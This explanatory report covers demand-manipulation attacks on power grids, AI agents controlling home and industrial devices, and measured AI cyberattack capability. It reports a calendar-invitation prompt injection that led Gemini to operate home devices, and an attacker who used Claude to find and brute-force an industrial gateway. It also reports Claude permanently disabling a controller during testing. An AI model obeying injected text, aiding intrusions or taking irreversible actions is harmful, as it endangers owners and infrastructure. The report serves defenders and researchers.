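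Power lines can fail after a much smaller change. Operators choose which power stations run, but physics determines how the current divides among the lines. If extra demand overloads one line and a relay disconnects it, its current moves to other lines, which may then fail too. Soltan and colleagues tested this on models of the Polish grid with about 3,000 connection points. On the model for the summer peak of 2008, a 1% rise in demand led to 263 line failures and left 86% of demand unmet. That rise would take 210,000 air conditioners, or one in each of 1.5% of Polish households.

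They then randomly raised demand in some places and lowered it in others, keeping the total unchanged. Changes adding up to about 80 MW were enough to cut off 85% of demand in the 2008 model. An attacker could try this repeatedly without knowing the layout of the grid, and operators would see little change in frequency.

However, on the 2004 model, the 1% rise disconnected only one line and nobody lost power. Random changes ten times as large as those in the 2008 test disconnected three of its lines, again without an outage. The lines in the 2008 model were more heavily loaded to begin with, which may explain much of the difference.

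Some attacks could make money for the owners of expensive reserve power stations rather than cause damage. A 5% rise in demand at peak hours, which would take about a million air conditioners in the Polish model, raised the cost of generation by as much as 20% because the operator had to buy power from these stations.

### The reply of 2019

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the attacks with more of the grid's protections included. They used a confidential model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points and about 82 GW of demand.

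The first test raised demand on the small test grid by 15%. Without load shedding, all three generators disconnected. With load shedding, relays cut off 15% of demand, the frequency recovered, and every generator and line stayed in service. This is the clearest evidence in the debate, because the grid and the attack were the same in both runs.

| Model | Change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Simulated result |
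|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, small test grid | Up about 30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnected |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2004 | Up 1% | About 180,000 | One line failed, no outage |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2004 | Up 10% | About 1.8 million | 46% of demand lost |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2008 | Up 1% | 210,000 | 86% of demand lost |
| Huang and colleagues, North America | Up 1% | About 820,000 | No protection needed |
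| Huang and colleagues, North America | Up 10% | About 8 million | 5% of demand cut off |
| Huang and colleagues, North America | Up 30% | About 24 million | Up to 25% of demand cut off; grid began to separate |
| Huang and colleagues, North America | Down 30% | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnected, then frequency recovered |

Even the milder results would be serious for the people affected. Cutting off 5% of this grid's demand means disconnecting more than 4 GW, roughly the demand of a million homes using 4 kW each. After the 30% rise, different regions ran at different frequencies, which would leave the grid more vulnerable to the next fault.

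Huang and colleagues also simulated an attempt to push the frequency down and then up again. After demand rose by 10%, the simulated attacker cut it by about twice that amount, and the frequency settled near 61.7 hertz. They report that no generator disconnected immediately. But under their settings, generators disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 hertz, so the generators would stay connected only if something lowered the frequency within that time.

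Each round of load shedding also disconnects some of the attacker's own devices, which makes the attack harder to repeat. It would take at least five rounds of the 10% attack to use up the 25% of demand that Texan rules set aside for load shedding.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The number of devices differs partly because the grids differ in size. Raising demand by 30% takes 90,000 air conditioners on a 315 MW grid and 24 million on an 82 GW grid. The smaller number therefore can't be used to estimate what an attacker would need in a real country, although it could apply to a small island.

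The two teams also treat overloaded lines differently. In the 2018 simulation, a line disconnected as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity. Real lines heat up and sag when overloaded, but operators may deliberately run them above their normal rating in an emergency. Huang and colleagues used a relay equation that disconnects a line sooner the more it is overloaded. With their settings, a line carrying 2.2 times its limit disconnects after about four seconds, while one carrying 1.9 times its limit stays in service. These settings may keep lines in service too long, because a sagging line can touch a tree before its relay disconnects it.

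Their disagreement about the 1% attack is about how well operators prepare. Grids normally have to survive the loss of any one component, a rule known as N-1. Texas keeps about 2.7 GW in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand was about 0.7 GW. Huang and colleagues therefore suspect that the Polish model of 2008 didn't meet the N-1 rule. Soltan and colleagues had argued that the rule isn't enough, because a lost power station and a rise in demand load the lines differently.

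Demand forecasts are commonly off by 1%, so a real grid as fragile as the 2008 model would probably have collapsed without an attacker. Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully model protections such as load shedding, so their cascades may show only the worst case.

Huang and colleagues make the stronger case about a total blackout, but their work has gaps too. They assumed every protection works as configured, and some past blackouts happened because a protection did not. They also spread the attack evenly over the whole grid, which makes any one line less likely to overload.

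Later research has concentrated on that gap. In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah studied an attacker who knows more about the grid and uses a measure of its stability to choose when and where to switch devices. They found that this attacker could do more harm than one who switches devices everywhere at random times. Cardenas had also worked on the 2019 reply, so the finding partly revised his own conclusion. The attacker would need to understand the grid as well as control the devices, much as an intruder who wants to do precise damage in a factory needs to understand the factory.

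Operators can prepare for such attacks. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* proposes ways to set power stations' output so that no line overloads immediately after a sudden change in demand, or so that operators can clear any overload quickly. Setting output this way could raise costs, because the cheapest mix of power stations may leave some lines with too little spare capacity.

### Inverters, batteries, chargers and data centres

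A solar inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current in step with the grid. Switching it off removes supply, which has the same effect on the balance between supply and demand as switching on an equally powerful heater. Switching off 600,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts each could remove 3 gigawatts in full sun, but nothing at night.

A home battery is more useful to an attacker than a heater of the same power because it can switch from supplying power to drawing it. If a battery supplying 5 kilowatts starts charging at 5 kilowatts, the balance between supply and demand shifts by 10 kilowatts. Car chargers also draw a lot of power, but only when a car is plugged in and its battery isn't full.

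*SUN:DOWN* (2025), a report by the security company Forescout, describes 46 new vulnerabilities in equipment and services from three leading solar manufacturers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some could have let an attacker control inverters through the manufacturers' cloud services. Forescout estimated that losing about 4.5 GW, less than 2% of Europe's roughly 270 GW of solar capacity, could push the continent's grid frequency down to 49 hertz.

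The 2% figure applies only when the panels are at full output. On a day when they produce a quarter of that, the attacker would need nearly 7%. The 4.5 GW figure also looks too low for a grid that is working normally. On 8 January 2021, a series of faults split the continental grid in two and left the north-western part about 6.3 GW short. Its frequency fell only to about 49.74 hertz, partly because industrial customers in France and Italy were disconnected, as they had agreed in advance. A 4.5 GW attack would probably use up the planned reserve and cause an emergency without pushing the frequency down to 49 hertz, unless the grid was already in trouble.

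An attack using data centres would need the fewest targets. Thirty data centres at 100 MW each use 3 GW, but an attacker would have to get into each one's power or cooling controls, or into the system that schedules its computing work. Staff usually monitor those systems, unlike a heater in an empty flat. Computing load can also change very quickly, and a company that schedules work across several sites could cause a large swing in demand by mistake.

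### How many makers' clouds would it take?

An attacker who controlled a manufacturer's cloud servers could avoid breaking into hundreds of thousands of devices separately. If one company had supplied the inverters for 5% of Europe's 270 GW of solar capacity, and its servers could control all of them, an attacker could control 13.5 GW of capacity. Even at a quarter of full output, that is more than 3 GW, so compromising one large inverter maker could be enough to disturb the grid.

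Disturbing a grid through heating and cooling devices would probably require control of a bigger company's devices, or those of several companies. Soltan and colleagues estimated that smart thermostats in North America could control 35 GW in 2018, assuming two 1-kilowatt air conditioners in each of 17.5 million homes. A company whose thermostats were in a fifth of those homes could in theory control 7 GW. But that load would be split among North America's separate grids, and on a hot afternoon most of the air conditioners would already be running, leaving fewer to switch on.

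Access to a manufacturer's cloud doesn't always give access to every device. The flaw at DJI let one customer reach about 7,000 robot vacuums. If these had been 3-kilowatt heaters, they would have drawn a total of 21 megawatts, too little to matter to a national grid. Some inverters have no internet connection, and large solar farms often have their own control systems, so a manufacturer's share of inverter sales overstates how much solar power its servers can switch on or off.

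Devices that share the same settings can create the same risk even if no cloud service controls them. Early German rules required small solar systems to disconnect when the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. Once there were hundreds of thousands of these systems, a modest rise in frequency could have removed several gigawatts of supply at once. Starting in 2012, Germany ordered owners to change the setting so that systems would reduce output gradually or disconnect at different frequencies.

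### Has it ever happened?

No botnet of household devices is publicly known to have caused a power cut. The intruders who cut power in Ukraine used grid companies' own control systems, and the Polish wind and solar farms attacked in 2025 kept generating. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, investigators blamed a rapid rise in voltage and found no evidence of a cyberattack.

The remote control needed to disturb a grid already exists, and companies use it for legitimate updates. In 2015 the American company Enphase remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters in Hawaii, most of them within a day, to help the local grid. Each inverter served a single solar panel, so together they handled less than 200 MW. That is far below the loss Europe's grid is planned to withstand, but it is a lot of power for an island.

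An accident in Virginia came closer to the scale of the simulations. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line caused repeated dips in voltage, and dozens of data centres switched to backup power to protect their computers. The grid lost about 1.5 GW of demand within a couple of minutes. The frequency rose by only about 0.05 hertz because Virginia is part of a very large grid, but operators had to act to bring the voltage down.

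A random delay built into each device would make an attack through a maker's cloud much less abrupt. Since 2022, Britain has required new home car chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to 10 minutes, before they respond to a scheduled change. If 273,000 chargers of 11 kilowatts with this delay received the same command to start charging, demand would rise by about 300 MW a minute instead of 3 GW at once. An intruder could bypass the delay by replacing the chargers' software, so the protection also depends on how well the maker secures its updates.

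## How do AI agents come to operate devices with their owners' permission?

An owner can give an AI agent control of a household's heating in a few minutes by linking the agent to the devices. An outsider would have to break into the owner's account, the maker's servers or the home network to get the same control. In tests, agents carry out simple requests fairly reliably but make many more mistakes when setting up rules that will run later.

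### From a request to a command

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to operate a device. In a home, the platform that connects the devices sends the model a description of each tool, which is a function the platform can run. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured call, a short text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the values to use. Ordinary software on the platform then checks the call and runs the function.

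Home Assistant is a free smart-home platform that people run on a computer at home. In May 2024, it announced an interface that lets language models use its controls (Home Assistant, 2024). Each tool in the interface has a name and usually a description of its purpose and a list of the values it accepts, according to hasscn.top's *面向大型语言模型的 Home Assistant API*, a Chinese mirror of Home Assistant's developer documentation.

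Suppose an owner types "make the bedroom ready for sleep". Her flat has a bedroom lamp, a motorised blind, a thermostat and an electronic lock on the front door.

1. **Permission.** The owner has already chosen which devices the agent may use. She has allowed the lamp, the blind and the thermostat but left out the lock.
2. **Description.** The platform sends the model her request, the tool descriptions and the current state of the three devices. The lamp is on, the blind is open and the thermostat is set to 21 degrees.
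3. **Calls.** The request mentions neither light nor temperature, so the model has to guess what she wants. It writes three calls, to turn off the lamp, close the blind and set the thermostat to 18. It could also ask her a question first.
4. **Confirmation.** Some apps ask the owner to approve a call before they send it. Anthropic's assistant Claude does this for every tool unless the owner tells it to stop asking, according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*.
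5. **Limits in the platform.** The platform rejects any call that names a missing tool or gives a value the tool doesn't accept.
6. **Limits in the device.** The platform passes the accepted commands to the devices, whose own controllers and safety parts still apply.
7. **Result.** The platform tells the model what happened. If the blind didn't respond, the model can try again or tell the owner. The developer documentation's sample code allows ten rounds of this.

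The platform's check catches badly formed calls better than bad decisions. If the model sent 180 degrees instead of 18, a thermostat tool with an upper limit of 30 would reject the call, but it would accept 28 degrees. The platform would also accept a call that closed the blind in the wrong bedroom.

Leaving the lock off the list is stronger protection, because the platform can refuse every call to the lock even if the model has misunderstood something. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) supports this with a small test in which an agent was asked for information from restricted parts of the system. The agent tried to get it with the tools it had, and failed.

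### Which assistants can act?

An owner can also connect Home Assistant to an outside app such as ChatGPT or Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI apps to tools. Home Assistant offers these apps two built-in sets of tools. One controls only the devices on the owner's list. The other, which requires an administrator's account, can read every device, log and history, and perform any action.

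By default, a new MCP connection offers both sets and any that add-ons contribute later, and its read-only option is off. An owner who accepts these defaults gives the app a way to operate the front-door lock, even though she left it off her list. She can prevent this by choosing only the device-control set. Claude's requests for approval would also help if she reads them.

If the app runs in the cloud, the home system has to be accessible from the internet, either through Home Assistant's own cloud service or by another method. The owner can avoid this by running a model on a computer at home. By default, Home Assistant limits such a model to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the list of devices. A shorter list limits which devices the agent can operate and leaves more room for the conversation.

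Google's Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant on speakers and smart displays, also acts directly. Early access began in October 2025, and by June 2026 more than 3.5 million users had opted in, according to a company email that 9to5Google (2026) reported. Google's *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (2026) announced early access in Australia in April 2026. Once a household switches, the assistant is available to everyone in the home, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, so one person's decision to opt in also affects children, guests and flatmates.

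Some users have had problems with the change. ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) relays complaints that device controls and automations that had worked under Google Assistant became inconsistent. T3's *Google’s latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* describes a problem that Google has since fixed, in which Gemini sometimes failed to connect "turn them back on" to the living-room lights it had just turned off. Keverenge's *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes for follow-up* (2026) reports that Google had also finished rolling out faster responses to common commands by late November. Complaints in online forums can't establish a failure rate, because people whose devices work seldom post about them.

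Amazon's Alexa+ can operate household devices when someone asks. Industrial assistants usually have less freedom. Siemens's Industrial Copilot, for example, helps engineers write controller programs, but an engineer still has to check each program and load it onto the controller.

### How often do agents get it right?

The most detailed test so far is *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities. They built a simulated home and gave 13 language models 1,100 tasks in it. For control tasks, the simulator compared the home's final state with the intended one, so a model failed if it left a device in the wrong state or changed a device that the request didn't concern.

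Each model was tested in two ways. In the first, it received a summary of the whole home and had to answer at once. In the second, it started with basic lists of rooms and devices and used tools to look up the rest, which is closer to how a real agent works. The table gives success rates for three models in the second version.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
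| One clear action | 94% | 87% | 69% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84% | 53% | 46% |
| Vague requests | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| Rules that run later | 64% | 64% | 21% |
| Conversations over several turns | 89% | 85% | 65% |
| Remembered preferences | 86% | 74% | 57% |
| Questions about the home | 88% | 94% | 76% |
| Average | 85% | 76% | 57% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average of the 13 models. It still failed 6% of the simplest tasks, so a household that gave it 20 such commands a day would see about one mistake daily. A lamp turned on by mistake is easy to notice and correct. Qwen3.5-4B was the smallest model in the test, and small models are the easiest to run on a home computer. A household that runs one to keep its data at home may therefore have to accept more errors.

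Rules were the hardest task, and no model got more than 71% of them right in either version. A rule might turn on the hall and staircase lights at a set brightness when a sensor detects movement. To pass, the model had to get both the trigger and the action right. Errors in rules matter more than a wrong command because a faulty rule can repeat every night, including when nobody is home.

Looking things up raised the average scores of 11 of the 13 models. It helped most with vague requests, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 61% to 91%. But each extra step can introduce an error. GPT-5.4 got 65% of the rules right when it answered at once and 49% when it worked step by step. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* also found that most models did worse on multi-device tasks when they worked in a loop of acting and checking. On a separate set of tasks designed to test resilience, agents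 using the loop generally did as well or better.

*SMH-Bench* also examined DeepSeek-V3.2's failures. The most common cause in both versions was a missing or badly formed part of the answer. When the model had to answer at once, it often acted when it should have asked a question. When it could look things up, it often used far more tools than it needed.

Models also did worse in larger homes, the largest of which had 31 rooms and 135 devices. The size of the decline is unclear because the paper gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 83.8% in the most complex homes when it answered at once, slightly higher than its average for all homes.

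*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) counts extra, missing and invalid commands separately across 97 tasks, because a single success rate doesn't show what kind of mistake an agent makes. A missing command might only leave a blind open, while an extra one could unlock a door if the owner has given the agent access to the lock. Sasha, an older agent that handles each request in a single step, often left out necessary commands on complex tasks.

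Simulations also leave out much of what happens in a real home. *HomeBench* (2025), which includes instructions that can't be carried out, passes a model that writes the right calls to virtual devices. *SimuHome* (2025) criticises earlier tests for not simulating how a device's actions change conditions in the home over time. An agent could pass such a test by turning on a heater in a room with an open window, even though the room would stay cold. None of these tests measures how well an agent copes with a stuck blind or a failed sensor in a real house.

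### Data-centre cooling

Google has let AI software control the cooling in some of its data centres since at least 2018, making this one of the longest-running cases of delegated control. The software uses neural networks trained on sensor readings, rather than a language model, to choose settings for equipment such as fans and pumps.

From 2016, the AI system for data centre cooling only made recommendations, and staff decided whether to follow them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could act by itself. In the automatic version, the software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted settings to the data centre. A person approving every decision would have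 to review 288 a day.

Google describes eight safeguards. The software discards any action it rates as low-confidence. It checks the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checks them again when they arrive. Google monitors the system continuously and keeps the cloud software constantly connected to the equipment. If the software breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Rule-based controls serve as a backup, and operators can take over at any time.

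The local controls are essential because the cloud software may act too slowly in an emergency. It makes only one decision every five minutes, and a server room that loses all cooling can warm by 10 degrees within minutes.

Gamble and Gao report that the automatic system's energy saving grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the saving at around 40% for the earlier, advisory version. Google had deliberately kept the automatic system within a narrower range of settings for safety, which may explain some of the difference. The two figures, both from Google, may also use different baselines. It isn't clear how widely the automatic version is now used. In 2018 it ran at several data centres. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes neural networks across Google's global fleet but repeats the 40%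 figure from the advisory version.

Independent evidence is limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, cites cost reductions in the low double digits for one influential method, but concludes that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms.

Simulations suggest that which actuators a program can control may matter as much as the software itself. *LC-Opt* (2025) simulated a data centre with liquid cooling. A trained program that could adjust the valves feeding groups of servers cut the cooling towers' power use by about 8% compared with fixed rules, and kept temperatures in the ideal range 77% of the time, the same as the rules did. A version that could not control the valves saved as much power but kept temperatures in range only 65% of the time.

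### A calendar invitation that opens a window

Google's cooling software reads sensors, so an outsider can't mislead it with a message. A household assistant often reads email and calendars as well as controlling devices, and its language model can mistake text in a message for an instruction from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. They sent their own accounts calendar invitations with instructions in the titles. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the titles along with the rest of the calendar. After the user's next ordinary reply, such as "thanks", Gemini opened the windows, switched on a boiler or turned on the lights in a real flat. Most of the 14 attacks they demonstrated affected data or apps rather than household equipment.

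Google had tried to prevent one part of the assistant from triggering another. Only a central model could direct the other parts, so the part that read the calendar could not operate the home by itself. The separation failed because the central model received the untrusted calendar text as part of its input, and that text influenced what the model did next.

The sender never logged in to anything. The devices accepted the commands because they came from an assistant that had the owner's permission, so better passwords on the boiler would not have helped.

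Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, partly because an attacker needed only a laptop and the victim's email address. This rating probably overstates the danger to a random household, because some users' calendar settings block invitations from unknown senders, and the researchers knew which devices they owned and what they had named them. A stranger writing to thousands of people would have to guess those details, but a former partner or flatmate would know them, and the researchers list people the victim knows as likely attackers.

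The researchers reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. Google said that before the findings became public, it had deployed confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and software that detects injected instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google's evidence that its defences work comes from its internal tests.

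Confirmation is probably the most dependable of these fixes for physical equipment, because it still works when the detector misses an attack. But an assistant that asks before switching every light is slower than using the switch by hand. Having it ask only before it opens windows, unlocks doors or starts heaters would preserve most of the convenience.

### What security agencies recommend for industry

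On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide for companies that run critical infrastructure. It covers language models and older kinds of machine learning. The agencies first ask operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job instead of AI.

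CISA and its partners recommend limiting how far AI can actively control equipment without a person involved, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because a model can invent plausible but false information. In their outline of a plant's network, predictive models mostly work near the equipment, while language models work in the business network on data exported from the plant.

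Operators should test an AI system away from live equipment first and set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products and let the operator switch those features off. Staff should also keep practising manual operation, which kept many American water systems running after the attacks of July 2026.

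The agencies prefer that the plant send data out without giving the AI system permanent access. That suits an assistant that predicts when a generator will need repair, because a person can read the prediction and act on it. An AI system that controls equipment directly also needs a way to send commands back to the plant. The plant's own control system could fetch suggested settings and check them before use. This would avoid an open connection from outside, but the plant could still receive false suggestions.

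Google's cooling system follows much of this advice, including local checks, fallback to ordinary rules and human override, but a person doesn't approve each action. This is compatible with the guidance, under which operators should limit such control but need not ban it. Approval protects a plant only if the person has the time and knowledge to judge what the AI proposes, and an operator who approved 288 settings a day would probably stop reading them.

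### Is permitted access growing faster than exposure is shrinking?

Censys and Bitsight both found little recent change in the number of exposed industrial devices, so unprotected exposure doesn't seem to be shrinking worldwide. Gemini for Home gained more than 3.5 million early users in about eight months. In homes, the access owners give AI agents is therefore growing much faster than exposure is changing.

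This comparison is weak evidence about physical risk because the two counts measure different things. An exposed host may be a pump controller that accepts commands from anyone, while a Gemini user may own one smart lamp. Many of these users could already control the same lamp through Google Assistant, so the number of devices open to remote commands may have grown much less than the number of Gemini users. Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home* mentions access to "hundreds of millions of devices", but that figure counts devices reachable through Google's programming interfaces, not devices that Gemini operates.

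The available data don't show how widely AI agents operate pumps, valves and factory machines with their owners' permission. A useful count would cover the controllers that an AI agent has write access to, and separate out those where a person approves each change. Sales figures for industrial assistants can't replace that count, because many of those products only draft programs or give advice.

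Giving an agent permission to operate a device can also increase the device's exposure. A home system that was reachable only from the local network may become reachable from the internet when its owner connects a cloud-based agent. A scan could then find the system, though its login protects it as long as the password is strong and the software has no serious flaw.

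## How well can AI agents break into and operate industrial controllers?

In a simulation, an AI agent has carried out a complete attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody has publicly documented an agent doing the same at a working plant. In real intrusions, attackers have mostly used AI to pick out targets and write software. In a laboratory test on a real controller, a specialist had to keep correcting the model.

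### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official and personal data. Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material and found that the attacker had relied on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area, and Dragos helped Gambit examine that intrusion.

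Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, while GPT models processed the collected data and summarised it in Spanish.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between a plant's control systems and its office network. The attacker hadn't been looking for industrial equipment, but Claude recognised what the gateway was for, rated it an important target and noticed that a single password protected it. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control network.

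The Monterrey attempt failed at an ordinary login page, before the attacker could send a command to a pump. Although the password was enough in this case, Dragos concludes that keeping intruders out is becoming insufficient by itself and that plants also need to monitor their control networks. That may be right as models improve, but Dragos sells such monitoring.

The attacker mainly gained speed from using Claude. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the attacker entering the office network, and Dragos says a person mapping the network by hand would normally take considerably longer. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of the main script, based on publicly known techniques. A program for controlling infected computers went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos found no new methods for attacking industrial systems.

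A person gave Claude its task, so the attack wasn't autonomous from start to finish. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI did the vast majority of the technical work across the campaign, but the attacker broke into several victims' systems manually, according to Gambit. The case came to light only because researchers recovered the attacker's files, so it doesn't show how common such intrusions are.

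### What the Siemens warning establishes

Attackers have also used AI to write software that targets Siemens controllers, according to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and two other agencies. NSA (2026) announced the warning on 19 August. The attackers use internet scanning services to find Siemens controllers in the United States that have outdated software or weak protection. AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, can then read and change the controllers' memory, settings and programs. The targets include Siemens's F-series safety controllers.

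The agencies say unauthorised access "could" injure people, damage equipment and halt production, but they don't report a plant where any of this happened. They think the attackers are probably studying targets and refining their tools to cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

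This doesn't rule out small physical effects, because the attackers wrote data to controllers and staff could mistake a brief disturbance for an ordinary fault.

The agencies don't name a group or country. Their warning came less than a month after the July attacks on American water systems, but they don't attribute both to the same people.

The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools, but they give no measurements and don't explain how they know AI wrote the scripts. The scripts rely on free software that already handles communication with Siemens controllers, so a competent programmer could probably have written something similar in a few days. AI may have helped most if the attackers lacked that skill or wanted many variants quickly. The agencies describe AI as a programming aid, not as an agent that decides what to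 do with a controller.

Other attackers use AI in much the same way. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) names three more groups that used, or probably used, AI-written code in a single quarter. One of them was attacking Russian defence companies.

### One controller, one expert and $535.74

In 2026, Forescout researchers gave Claude a harder task, which was to adapt their working attack on one WAGO controller to a similar model. The attack uses a publicly known software flaw to run the intruder's own code on the controller, which can give more control than the device's normal commands allow. The researchers provided the existing attack, a copy of the second controller's software, analysis tools and a real device to test on.

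In one early session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misread the software and produced an attack that didn't work. With the help of its notes, Claude crashed the controller in the next session. Taking control of it was much harder. Claude followed false leads, and several sessions reached the limit on how much text the model could handle. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when unsure, showed it where the flaw was, and worked through parts of the code with it.

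The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees (about $63 an hour), not counting the researcher's pay. After finding the main obstacle, Claude took 12 minutes to get from a test that did nothing to two harmless demonstrations, which made the controller send messages over the network but didn't operate any pumps or valves.

The researchers then asked for a version that would let them keep controlling the device. While testing one, Claude overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and disabled the controller for good. That might not matter to an intruder who only wanted to stop a plant, but one who wanted precise control would no longer have a working controller to use.

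Claude destroyed the controller while doing what the researchers had asked. Forescout therefore considers mistakes by authorised agents a more immediate risk than agents deciding on their own to attack. An engineer who asked an agent to test a plant's only controller could lose it in the same way.

Forescout accepts that the same researcher could have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI. The experiment suggests that a novice would have failed, because Claude needed answers that only a specialist could give. But it tested only one attack on one device, and stronger models than Opus 4.6 already existed when Forescout published its results.

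If adapting the attack cost about $540 for each of 100 controller models, the fees would total about $54,000, which a government could easily afford. A specialist who had to sit through every session would need more than 850 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Expert time limits this method more than money does, and an AI model that needed less help would remove much of that limit.

### Cooling Tower

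The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what agents can do without an expert's help. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses that an agent has to exploit one after another. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

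Cooling Tower was harder for AI models than the corporate range, although it has fewer steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the corporate range. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary computing steps, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later failed at the same kind of step. These failures are weak evidence of whether either model could operate a controller, because both got stuck before they had to.

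A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished Cooling Tower, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May.

| Model | Corporate network finished | Cooling Tower finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

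Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The first completion came from another version of the same model, weeks after AISI had reported that the model couldn't do it, so a failure on such a test can quickly become outdated.

Cooling Tower is also much easier to attack than a well-defended plant. The agent starts with access to a small network that was designed to have a route to the goal. There are no defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. At a real plant, staff might cut the connection after the first failed attempt that set off an alarm.

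Cost would do little to stop an attacker from trying again. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and using all of them costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. Detection is a much bigger obstacle, but the simulation leaves it out.

Finishing the range also doesn't show that an agent could cause lasting damage. Many American water utilities recovered in July by switching to manual control or restoring a backup, and nobody in the simulation does either.

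### Newer models

AISI also measures progress on shorter hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, although AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

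None of this directly measures skill with industrial equipment. But models had been getting stuck on the ordinary computing steps of Cooling Tower, so better general hacking skills could help them reach controllers even if they learned nothing new about how the equipment works.

Later models kept improving. *It was in the system card*, by the blogger onyxdigital, quotes AISI findings that Claude Opus 5 finished the corporate range in 8 of 10 attempts in July. AISI judged this comparable to the performance of Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5.

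*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a more realistic test by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware, without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. It solved none of the hardest challenges and didn't succeed against any fully hardened target.

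Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, even though it was much better at finding flaws and carrying out long attacks. Its average success rate on Irregular's evasion tasks was 52%, against 51% for Sol. This matters much more at a plant that monitors its network than at an unstaffed pumping station where nobody checks the logs. Irregular's published examples involve a database, a browser and a mobile device, so they don't show how Astra would do against an industrial controller.

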